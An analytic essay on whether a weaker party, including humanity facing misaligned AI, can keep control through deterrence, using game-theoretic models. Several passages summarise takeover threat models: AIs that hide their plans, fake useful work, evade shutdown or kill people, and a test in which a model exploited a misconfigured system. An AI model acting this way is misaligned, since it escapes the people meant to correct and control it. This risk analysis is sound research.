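# Whether a weaker party can keep control through defence and deterrence against a stronger or more intelligent rival

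## The argument and the terms it depends on

Deterrence is the attempt to dissuade a rival from attacking by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring more losses than gains. Much of the theory developed from the study of states, especially the nuclear powers of the Cold War, which could destroy each other. Deterrence is harder when one side is outmatched, meaning inferior to its rival in strength (resources, numbers, weapons), intelligence (planning, invention, persuasion), or both. A small state facing a large one is outmatched in strength. Humanity might one day be outmatched in both by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with those of the people they affect.

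There is a hopeful argument that an outmatched group can keep what it has without being able to win a war:

1. The weaker group holds something of value to its rival, such as land, energy or computing hardware.
2. The group can make that thing costly to seize.
3. The rival has other sources of the same thing (for an advanced AI, perhaps in space).
4. So the rival goes to those other sources and leaves the group alone.

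The argument doesn't depend on the rival's goodwill. The main objection is that defences only delay the rival. If it keeps growing, it will eventually be able to overcome the same defences with little effort, and by then it may have used up the easier sources of what it wants.

### When an attack pays

In its simplest form, the rule is that an attack pays when

p × V > C

where p is the attacker's chance of success, V is the value of the holdings to the attacker, and C is what the attacker spends and suffers, win or lose. Take V = 100, p = 0.5 and C = 60. The attack brings in 50 on average and costs 60, so the attacker loses 10 on average, and a calculating attacker stays at home. Note that the defender in this example would lose the war half the time. It doesn't have to be the likely winner.

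Now weaken the defences so that p rises to 0.9. The attack is worth 90 − 60 = 30, and it pays. The defender has two ways to repair this. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed: stronger fortifications bring p back down to 0.5 and the attacker's average result back to −10. Deterrence by punishment threatens a loss greater than the gain, even if the attack succeeds: p stays at 0.9, but the prospect of retaliation raises C from 60 to 100, and the result is again −10. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, draws the same distinction and adds that punishment may persuade a rival "to pursue other options", which is exactly what the hopeful argument needs. (In practice the two overlap, since defenders who lower p by fighting also destroy the attacker's forces, and that raises C.)

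The simple rule leaves out what the rival gets if it does not attack. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) includes this. The attacker multiplies the benefit of winning by the probability of winning, subtracts what it would lose by fighting, and compares the result with its payoff from the status quo. If the rival could get 20 from another source, an attack worth only 10 would be a mistake, so the weaker group needs less defence than the simple rule implies. That holds only if the rival cannot do both. The comparison can also work against the defender. If a rival expects to lose 20 by holding back, for example if it thinks the other side is about to strike, it does better to launch an attack that loses it 10.

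V is what the rival thinks the prize is worth, and the prize may include being rid of the defender. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling says that early in his career Genghis Khan followed the creed that the vanquished could never become friends, so the victor's safety required their deaths. Resources elsewhere would not satisfy a rival who believed this.

Whether a weaker group can defend itself depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the ratio of the resources an attacker needs to take something to the resources a defender needs to keep it. If the attacker must use three units for every one the defender uses, a group with a little over a third of its rival's resources can hold out even if the rival commits everything it has. If the defender must use three units for every one the attacker uses, even a group with the same resources as its rival would lose.

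Nakao's model also suggests that the better kind of deterrence for a weaker side depends on how much it can invest. Denial adds to the defender's conventional forces and so lowers the attacker's chance of winning. That chance depends on both sides' forces, each raised to a power greater than one, so a large advantage has a more than proportional effect. Each unit of punishment lowers the attacker's expected gain by the same amount. In Nakao's example, the attacker has 2 units of force, gains 5 by winning and loses 5 by losing, so he expects to gain 5 against an undefended target. A defender with 1 unit can reduce that to about 3.9 through denial or 3 through punishment. With 2 units, denial reduces it to 0 and punishment to 1. Denial becomes the better investment at about 1.5 units, or three quarters of the attacker's force.

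So Nakao concludes that badly outmatched parties should put everything into punishment, and gives North Korea and terrorist organisations as examples. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that even a very weak party can hurt a strong one in proportion to what it spends. It also conflicts with some of the evidence. Nakao cites empirical work by Robert Pape and by Monica Toft and Yuri Zhukov that found denial more effective than punishment, though they studied campaigns already under way, not attacks that were deterred. And according to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), small states have favoured denial. One possible reason is geography, which Nakao lists among the factors still to be added to the model. A small state behind mountains or water may get more denial for its money than the formula implies.

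### What a deterrent needs

Denial needs forces in or near the likely place of attack. They must be large enough to make victory difficult, and the rival must know about them. But The American Interest points out that the trigger for such a defence is hard to misread, because it is contact with the invader.

To deter a rival by threatening punishment, the weaker party must be able to hit something the rival cares about, even after the rival has attacked first. Strategists call this second-strike capability. A small arsenal that the rival can find and destroy on the first day deters very little.

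Schelling argues that a side too weak to win can still make threats, because it can still hurt its opponent. Two armies cannot both overpower each other, but two peoples can both hurt each other, and one side's suffering does nothing to relieve the other's. He gives the example of the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough fear and frustration to influence their decisions. To use the power to hurt, a side has to know what its adversary treasures, and the adversary has to have something to lose. A driver can bluff another driver at an intersection, but Schelling remarks that the same threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". These conditions create a difficulty in the AI case, because people may not know what a misaligned AI values, and a system that runs as many copies on many machines might lose little when retaliation destroys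 one data centre.

The rival must also believe the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the detonator. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it. A country's threat to fight an invader is easy to believe, but a threat to retaliate after the country has fallen is harder to believe, because retaliation recovers nothing. So if Nakao is right that the weakest parties must rely on punishment, they must rely on the threat that is harder to make convincing. Schelling's remedy is to give up the choice in advance, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it has to fight.

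A rival must understand a threat to believe it, so a threat fails against someone who cannot hear or understand it. It also fails against someone who cannot control himself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Deterrence* (2019) tells planners to study how an adversary might interpret their actions, and why, which is already hard between human governments.

Finally, the rival must expect to be better off if it holds back. "One more step and I'll shoot" works as a threat only if the person threatened believes he won't be shot if he stops. McCallion, who takes the point from Schelling, observes that a man who expects to be shot either way may as well grab for the gun. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) lists three things an adversary weighs: the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of restraint. An AI that expected people to shut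 it down or retrain it at the first opportunity would have little reason to wait, however good the defences were, unless people could credibly offer it something better. Arming can further weaken a rival's reason to wait, because the rival may mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack.

Even when all of these conditions hold, deterrence can fail. Per Concordiam's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* repeats a warning that a highly motivated challenger may attack even when it will probably fail, which is why strategists often back denial with punishment. How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. The UK Ministry of Defence separates threats that a country must deter completely, such as nuclear attack, from those where it can absorb an occasional failure, such as Hamas rocket fire at Israel. A group that would not survive its first defeat is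 in the same position as a country facing nuclear attack. If an attack would destroy the group half the time, the group is still in grave danger even though the attacker would lose 10 on average.

### Strength and intelligence

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could outmatch people through numbers, without being more intelligent. He assumes that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Whoever trains the first AI that can do roughly anything a person can do from a computer would therefore already have enough computing power to run a great many copies. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that this would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed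 forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might take their number into the billions.

The calculation is about population, and it is at least as uncertain as Cotra's estimates, on which it depends. Karnofsky also explicitly assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves their reasons to other posts. He thinks the AIs would get around the obvious defence, switching off their servers, by acquiring property safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or fake useful work while using a company's machines for their own ends. He also doesn't expect people to be safe just because many companies and governments would have their own AIs, since those AIs might side with each other.

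The hopeful argument can also favour the AIs, because in his scenario they are at first the weaker party. He suggests that once they have a headquarters, they could build up enough destructive potential to make people hesitate to attack it, as many small countries deter attack today. Deterrence would then protect the AIs while they grow into the stronger party.

The argument from superior intelligence does not depend on numbers. Karnofsky attributes its standard form to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It could hack into software across the world, manipulate people, and design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to beat human militaries. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It,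 Everyone Dies*, adds that such a system would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed anything, it might be running on computers that nobody would agree to turn off.

The difference shows up in the attack rule, because each way of attacking has its own p and C, and a defender can set them only for the ways it has thought of. Suppose the defended front still offers p = 0.5 at a cost of 60. If the rival finds another way in that works only 30% of the time but costs 5, that attack is worth 30 − 5 = 25, so the rival gains by attacking even though the defended front is as strong as before.

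Invention can open such a route, such as a weapon that the fortifications were never built to stop. Deception can keep the defence from responding at all, since a garrison won't fight a rival who never seems to invade, and nobody can retaliate without knowing that an attack happened and who made it. Persuasion works on the defenders themselves, and a rival that can talk the guards into opening the gate doesn't need a siege. Merely human-level AIs could do some of this too (the ones Karnofsky describes deceive and recruit freely), so strength and intelligence can't be cleanly separated. But a rival with only an advantage in numbers mostly has to attack in ways that the defender can recognise and prepare for, while a more intelligent rival may not have to.

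A rival's intelligence can also help the defender, because a cleverer rival is less likely to misread a genuine threat or blunder into a war it would lose. But it is presumably better at spotting a bluff, so Conrad's chemist would be less safe if his threat were fake. Separately, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that there is an easy way around a defence. If Anyone Builds It argues mainly from the AI's incentives and the poor state of human cybersecurity. That is a good reason to worry about anything protected by software, but a weaker reason to assume that every physical defence has a similar flaw.

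## Whether a stronger rival would look for resources elsewhere

The hopeful argument depends on the rival having other sources of whatever the weaker group is defending. An advanced AI would have plenty. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) puts the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 21 trillion times the 18.35 trillion or so watts that humanity used in 2019. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that AIs would realise that most resources are in space.

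### The case for going elsewhere

Machines are better suited to space than people are, since they don't need air or food. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, concludes from this that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares them to the humans who left the Rift Valley in East Africa, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. But the comparison doesn't support his conclusion, because humans kept living in East Africa as they spread over the rest of the world.

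*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), on whether extraterrestrials would have any reason to attack Earth, gives a more careful version of this argument. A civilisation that can already live in space would gain very little from one more planet, and it might find asteroid belts and gas giants more attractive. Destroying a species that can't harm it wouldn't make it safer. But these aliens would already have a space industry, while an AI made by humans would start out on Earth, depending on human factories and power stations, among people who could switch it off.

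*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) starts from a model by Saklakov in which an AI under human control runs some risk of shutdown at every step and can accept a one-time loss to fight its way out of that risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) Potapov gives the AI another option, which is to cooperate with people while it builds an industrial base somewhere else. His example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and plenty of useful minerals. At first the base would need precision parts from Earth, so a war would cut the AI off from its suppliers when it needed them most. As more of its computing and manufacturing moved off Earth, people would have less power to shut it down, and it would have less reason to fight them for its own safety. The argument doesn't assume that the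 AI is benevolent. Potapov thinks the project could take several decades to a century.

This is the best case for "elsewhere", and it is much stronger for the early years than for the later ones. Independence would remove the AI's fear of shutdown, but it would also remove the thing that made war expensive, which was its need for Earth's factories. Potapov raises the problem himself and asks why the AI wouldn't turn on people once it was safe to do so. His answer is that the main pressures towards conflict, shutdown and competition for Earth's resources, would have faded by then. That seems right for shutdown. For resources it assumes the thing in dispute, namely that an AI with plenty elsewhere would stop wanting what is on Earth. (Potapov doesn't claim to have removed the need for alignment, and his argument is qualitative. He says that someone could formalise it by adding a variable for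 the AI's dependence on Earth.)

### A rival that can do both

An attack on a defended territory with V = 100, p = 0.77 and C = 50 nets 0.77 × 100 − 50 = 27 on average. Suppose the rival could net 200 from other sources.

If a rival must choose between attacking and going elsewhere, it goes elsewhere, because 200 is more than 27. If it can do both, it does, and gets 227. The value of the other sources then doesn't affect whether it attacks, because attacking adds 27 whatever they are worth.

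*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses chimpanzees to argue that a stronger rival may take a weaker party's resources even when it has plenty of its own. Humans have plenty of land, hardly anyone hates chimpanzees, and some people work hard to protect them. Chimpanzees are still endangered, because people want land and wood and can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up anything they already have.

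Other resources protect the weaker side only if something forces the rival to choose between them and attacking. An AI with few factories, few rockets and little spare energy does have to choose, which is why Potapov's argument works best early on. Even then, the rival stays away only while the next unit of effort elsewhere would yield more than the same effort spent on the attack. Suppose that each project elsewhere takes as much effort as the attack, that the rival can manage one project at a time, and that it starts with the richest source, with each project netting 40% less than the one before. The first five projects would net 200, 120, 72, 43 and 26. The attack would net 27, so the rival would come back for the defended land after the fourth project.

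Richer alternatives delay the rival's return, but not in proportion to the extra resources. If the first project nets 2,000 and the rate of decline stays the same, the rival returns after nine projects, so ten times the resources keep it away for only a little over twice as long. Growth can also shorten the delay. If the rival gets stronger while it is away and the cost of attacking falls from 50 to 30, the attack nets 47 and the rival returns after three of the original projects. If the defender raised the cost of attacking to 80, the attack would net −3, and neither kind of rival would gain by attacking, however little was left elsewhere. The abundance of space is useful to the weaker side mainly because it gives them time to build that kind of defence, which has to keep up with the rival's growth.

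Only a small part of space holds resources that are easy to reach. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI that had already put the rest of the solar system to use would face a long trip to its next big source, with Earth right next to it. Resources within the solar system aren't necessarily easy to use either. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* proposes building over 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and estimates that they would take up to fifty years to supply as much power as humanity used in 2019. An advanced AI might be far quicker, but until it had that kind of industry, the easiest energy and metal to get would be on Earth, where people would be using them.

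The "do both" reply also assumes that the rival still wants more after it has a lot. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content, and would then have no use for infinite water, energy or land. He notes that people's consumption of goods has levelled off as societies have become richer. He also wants to develop space faster, so that people and AIs compete less for the same things.

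*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that a mixture of goals is insatiable if even one of them is. A diver wants only so much oxygen but may always want to make the world a bit better. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could keep spending energy on making sure the car was red and guarding it against anyone who might repaint it. A contented AI of Smith's kind might guard its contentment in the same way. An AI that wanted just a few solar systems would begin its work on Earth, and could wreck the planet in the process.

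One can easily imagine an AI that wants only a limited amount of resources, so the argument from insatiable goals is inconclusive. Yudkowsky gives another reason to doubt that such AIs would settle the matter: nobody would stop after building one. If OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, he says, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI asked its o1-preview model to break into a computer that had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print out the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that a system would want ever more resources for itself after finishing its task.

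### What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

An AI's gain from taking Earth depends partly on how much of the Sun's light Earth receives. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately). It would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

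The figure is right. Earth blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, so its share of the light is

R² ÷ 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

and that fraction of $170 billion is indeed about $77.

A real swarm might have to give up more sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting across a single hole unless each one turned edge-on as it passed. The simpler design leaves a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. Earth is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians wide as seen from the Sun, and a band that wide around the middle of a sphere covers about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of its surface (half the width in radians). The swarm would therefore give up over 90,000 times as much sunlight as with the single hole, and the equivalent sum for Arnault would be about $7 million.

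Even that figure is too low for a swarm close to the Sun, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, someone on Earth looking through such a narrow gap would see less than 1% of the Sun's disc. To leave Earth all its light, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km wide. That is 0.7% of the swarm, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be more than $1 billion. The AI could recover most of this loss by building more collectors behind the gap to catch the light that would miss Earth.

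Leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth's sunlight may not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the collectors get hot and radiate heat. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that life on Earth could survive alongside a photovoltaic sphere only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. The paper describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun that would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. This sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Collecting a given share of sunlight at that distance takes about 30 times the area needed at Mercury's distance. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable might therefore have to redesign the whole project, and the sunlight that falls on Earth would be a small part of what it gave up.

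Earth's share of the available resources also depends on which resource the AI is short of. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. If the AI were limited by building material near the Sun, Earth would be a large part of the supply.

All of these are estimates of what an AI would give up by leaving Earth alone, and most of them are tiny for an AI that has the rest of the solar system. But the attack rule doesn't take the rival's other income into account, so a gain that is small relative to that income can still justify an attack. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than 9,000 times the power that humanity used in 2019. To deter an AI from taking it, people would have to impose losses on that scale, which may be far beyond their ability.

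Yudkowsky argues that whether an AI would spare people depends mainly on its motives, not its resources. Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but his wealth has very little to do with whether he wants one. Similarly, an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, which is only about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that didn't care would have no reason to give up even that much. This is a good reply to people who argue only from the size of the solar system. But it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, which might be enough for it to spare them, since doing so would use so little energy.

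### Whether an indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. His first reason for expecting it to kill them is that plants and animals are fuel, and the AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun for energy. He argues that it would burn the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used. If it enclosed the Sun, the biosphere would freeze even if the AI never attacked it.

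The fuel argument is weak because the biosphere holds little energy compared with the Sun's output. Soares recalls, with a warning that he hasn't redone the sum in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If so, burning the entire biosphere would give, once, about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun puts out that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Fuel could matter to an AI that had no solar collectors yet and was in a great hurry, but it would hardly matter to one with a Dyson swarm.

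Soares's other main reason is safety. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring everyone, because people would try to evade the monitoring. As with Genghis Khan, resources elsewhere would not weaken this motive. The motive also creates a difficulty for humanity, because the computing hardware and industry that would help it defend itself are also what it would need to build a rival AI.

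In a long reply to the post, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, says that an AI takeover would be reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he puts the chance nearer 50% than 99% and criticises Soares for giving no quantities. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from speed, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding that might slow the AI down by about a month. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Another participant adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with the energy needed to keep the person alive.

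The numbers in these claims are guesses, but the claim about delay is easy to believe. The universe changes over billions of years, so an AI that started its expansion a year late should lose very little of what it could eventually reach. The resources needed to guard people are harder to estimate, because they depend on how well people could hide what they were doing.

Christiano argues that if sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against it would matter more than the resources themselves. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things it barely cares about, such as respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He sees no reason to be confident that an AI would care even less than that about the civilisation that made it.

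Christiano still expects a lot of danger, mostly from conflict. If several AIs were fighting each other, a few days' head start could decide which of them got most of the resources, and any AI that took care not to harm people could lose out. He and Potapov disagree about how an AI would act while it was still weak. Potapov thinks it would cooperate because it needed human industry, while Christiano thinks it might be especially lethal because it could not risk losing and had no safer way to win. Either could be right, depending on whether the AI expected people and other AIs to give it the time it needed.

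Soares replies that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly quickly. He says he meant the post to cover only an AI with no concern for people. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, much as people who set out to preserve nature might remove the parts they find cruel.

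*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this objection through examples. An AI might care about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes. These examples show that "caring a little" could mean many things, but not that the harmless meanings are rare. An AI that simply disliked killing the people it found on Earth would avoid several of these outcomes.

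*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Christiano that keeping people alive would take little from the AI. It would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The paper gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, perhaps because it cared or because someone else would reward it for doing so. A slight reason might still fail if the AI was impatient, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never acted on such a small priority. Allowing for these, the paper puts the chance that a slight reason exists and is enough at about 70%. A slight reason wouldn't prevent deaths from the takeover itself, however. Overall, the paper estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, with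 about a 25% chance of extinction.

By their own description, the notes are low-effort and very speculative. In a comment, one reader who shares many of the same intuitions gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Nobody has measured the motive, so the gap between 85% and 10–15% mostly reflects different views of how training shapes what an AI wants. The estimates of how much an AI would give up by sparing people are better supported, and they do make survival easier to imagine. But every figure from Redwood Research is conditional on AIs having already seized effectively all power. The survivors would depend on the AI having some small reason to spare them, and they would have no control over whether that reason lasted.

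## Models of attack and defence between unequal sides

People can't control whether a stronger AI would care about them, but they may have some control over how hard they are to attack. In the attack rule p × V > C, the attacker's chance of success p was just a number picked for the example. A contest success function is a formula that works p out from the efforts of the two sides. A common version is

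p = A^m / (A^m + (θD)^m)

where A is the attacker's effort (soldiers, weapons, money) and D is the defender's. The defender's advantage, θ, is the offence–defence balance: at θ = 3, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance. The last parameter, m, is decisiveness, which says how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. When m is low, luck matters a lot. When m is high, the side with more effective force nearly always wins.

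Suppose the defender has one unit of effort and θ = 3. The attacker's chance of winning is then:

| Attacker's effort | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

A defender outnumbered ten to one still wins almost a quarter of the time at m = 1. At a hundred to one it wins 3% of the time, and it would need about 33 times its current forces for an even chance.

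This limits what denial can do. If the prize is worth 100 and p is 0.77, an attacker is deterred if it expects the attack to cost more than 77. If p is 0.97, the cost has to be more than 97. As p approaches 1, denial contributes almost nothing, and only costs greater than the prize deter. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) use the term "Pyrrhic victory condition" for the case where war is so costly that a state prefers peace even to an attack that is certain to succeed. They suggest that nuclear weapons could create this condition if both sides had second-strike capability. In their model the winner also stops paying for arms, because it has no enemy left. The costs of war therefore have to exceed the value of what the winner takes plus what it saves on defence.

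θ covers more than weapons. Bressler and colleagues include geography, military doctrine and morale, and they give an example in which an attacker's own threats strengthened the defence. In 1260 the Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan threatened the Mamluk Sultanate with massacre if it resisted. The sultan told his troops that they had to win or die horribly, and they defeated the Mongols at Ain Jalut. Similar threats had often persuaded other opponents to give up without a fight, so the same tactic can push θ either way.

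All of these numbers are illustrative. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. The formulas can show which quantities matter and in which direction, but not the odds in a real war.

### Defences that make any attack unprofitable

So far the attacker's effort has been fixed, but a real attacker chooses how much to spend, and good enough defences might deter it from spending anything. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, study this possibility in a model that separates offensive weapons from fortifications. They focus on what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and everyone's property is completely secure.

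A stripped-down version with a fixed prize shows what this kind of security requires. Let m = 1, and let each unit of effort cost the attacker c. Its expected profit is

V × A / (A + θD) − cA

The first bit of effort is the most productive, since each further bit adds less to the chance of winning. Starting from zero, a small amount of effort raises the chance of winning by about 1/(θD) per unit, which is worth V/(θD). If that is no more than c, the attacker does best to spend nothing. The property is therefore completely secure when

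θD ≥ V / c

With V = 100, θ = 3 and c = 1, the defender needs about 33 units. (The threshold depends on decisiveness. At m = 2 it is half as high. If m is below 1, complete security is impossible, because the first sliver of effort always gains more than it costs.)

The attacker's total wealth doesn't appear in this condition. A rival with a million units still wouldn't attack, because committing even the first would lose it money. This is the clearest form of the argument that an outmatched group can deter a stronger rival. But growth usually lowers a rival's cost per unit of effort as well as giving it more units. If better factories or more automation cut c to 0.1, the defender needs 333 units to secure the same territory.

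Suppose the defender builds its fortifications first, at a cost of 1 per unit, and both sides value the territory at 100. Complete security is then worth buying only if θc is at least 2. It is worth buying at θ = 3 and c = 1, where θc is 3. If c falls to 0.1, θc is only 0.3, and the defender does best to spend 7.5, which gives it a 15% chance of keeping the territory.

A group defending its own survival would presumably value the territory much more than its attacker does. If it values the territory at 1,000, it should be willing to spend 333 on complete security, if it has that much. So θ, the attacker's costs and the defender's budget matter more here than the ratio of the two sides' total resources.

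Security in this kind of model also requires standing defences. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that two sides can't both stay unarmed under the ratio formula, because the smallest effort by either one would then win the whole prize.

### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argues in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to stronger rivals, because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

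Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through a simple version. Each side divides its resources between arms and production. Everything that the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the contest success function (with no advantage for either side) determines how they split it. If the two sides are equally productive and their resources aren't too unequal, each spends the same amount on arms:

m / (m + 1) × the average of the two sides' resources

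Suppose one side has 60 units of resources, the other has 40, and m = 1. Each spends 25 on arms. The richer side produces 35 and the poorer side 15. This makes a pool of 50, and each takes 25. The poorer side started with 40% of the resources and ends up with half the income.

The reason is that the poorer side has more to gain by fighting over the pool than by adding to it, since most of the pool comes from its rival. The richer side could outspend it on arms, but every unit it moves from production to arms shrinks a pool that it mostly filled itself. The poorer side still gains only relative to its rival, because its 25 is less than the 40 it could have produced in a secure peace.

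The equal split holds at m = 1 only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources. With a bigger gap, the poorer side puts everything into arms and still falls short. Solving the same model for a side with 10 units facing a side with 100 gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Weaker side's share of income | Weaker side's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.2 |
| 2 | 15% | 11.7 |
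| 3 | 9% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 6% | 4.9 |

The weaker side has 9% of the combined resources. Its share of income is larger than that at m = 1 and m = 2, about the same at m = 3, and smaller at m = 4. As Hirshleifer describes, the richer side ends up with a larger share of income than of resources only when conflict is decisive enough. When conflict is less decisive, extra arms bring the richer side little, and it soon prefers to put its resources into production. A moderate lead in arms wins nearly everything when decisiveness is high. At m = 4, the stronger side spends only about 20 units on arms and takes 94% of the income.

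Economists have since tested the paradox in laboratory contests, but there are two reasons within the theory to be careful about applying it to an outmatched humanity. First, Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the 30% share can equally well be a probability of winning everything, and that a side that cares only about its average income would be indifferent between the two. People wouldn't be indifferent, because a guaranteed 30% of the world's income would be tolerable, but a 30% chance of survival would be a catastrophe. Second, the stronger side holds back in this model only because arming reduces the income it wants to consume. A rival that wanted to be rid of the weaker side, or that expected one victory to settle the matter forever, would have reason to spend much more on arms.

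The equal split also may not hold when each additional unit a side produces is worth less than the last, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out.

The model has one more encouraging result, for rivals that are better at producing things rather than richer. A more productive side gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it arms less. The conditions that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive imply that a side four times as productive as its rival would make half as many arms and end up with a third of the income, if m = 1 and neither side puts all its resources into arms. An AI that was far better than people at science and manufacturing might therefore be reluctant to put effort into war. But this assumes that it isn't also better at making weapons. If it could make each weapon with a quarter of the resources people need, it would give up no more output per weapon than they do, and the effect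 would disappear.

### When the weaker side gives up

Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to any opponent who spends anything at all. Hirshleifer considers this unrealistic. A country that surrenders may keep something, because the victor has to find and extract the spoils. He proposes an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts:

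p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of difference matters. He thinks the ratio formula suits something like an ideal battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference formula suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and k = 0.04. The first side spends about 66 units and the second spends nothing. The second side still keeps about 7% of the prize, and it would do worse by fighting. So submission can be the weaker side's best choice when there is somewhere to hide or something the victor won't bother to take. It is doubtful that this would hold under a far more intelligent victor, since it would excel at finding things.

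The two formulas also give different results when both sides grow by the same proportion. If the attacker goes from 10 units to 100 and the defender from 1 to 10, the ratio formula gives the same odds as before, because the ratio is still ten to one. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, the gap grows from 9 to 90 and the attacker's chance of winning rises from 0.59 to 0.97, so a weaker side can lose ground even if it grows at the same percentage rate as its rival.

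### Numbers against effectiveness

An outnumbered side can try to make each of its units more effective. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much more effective they would have to be, which depends on how the two sides fight.

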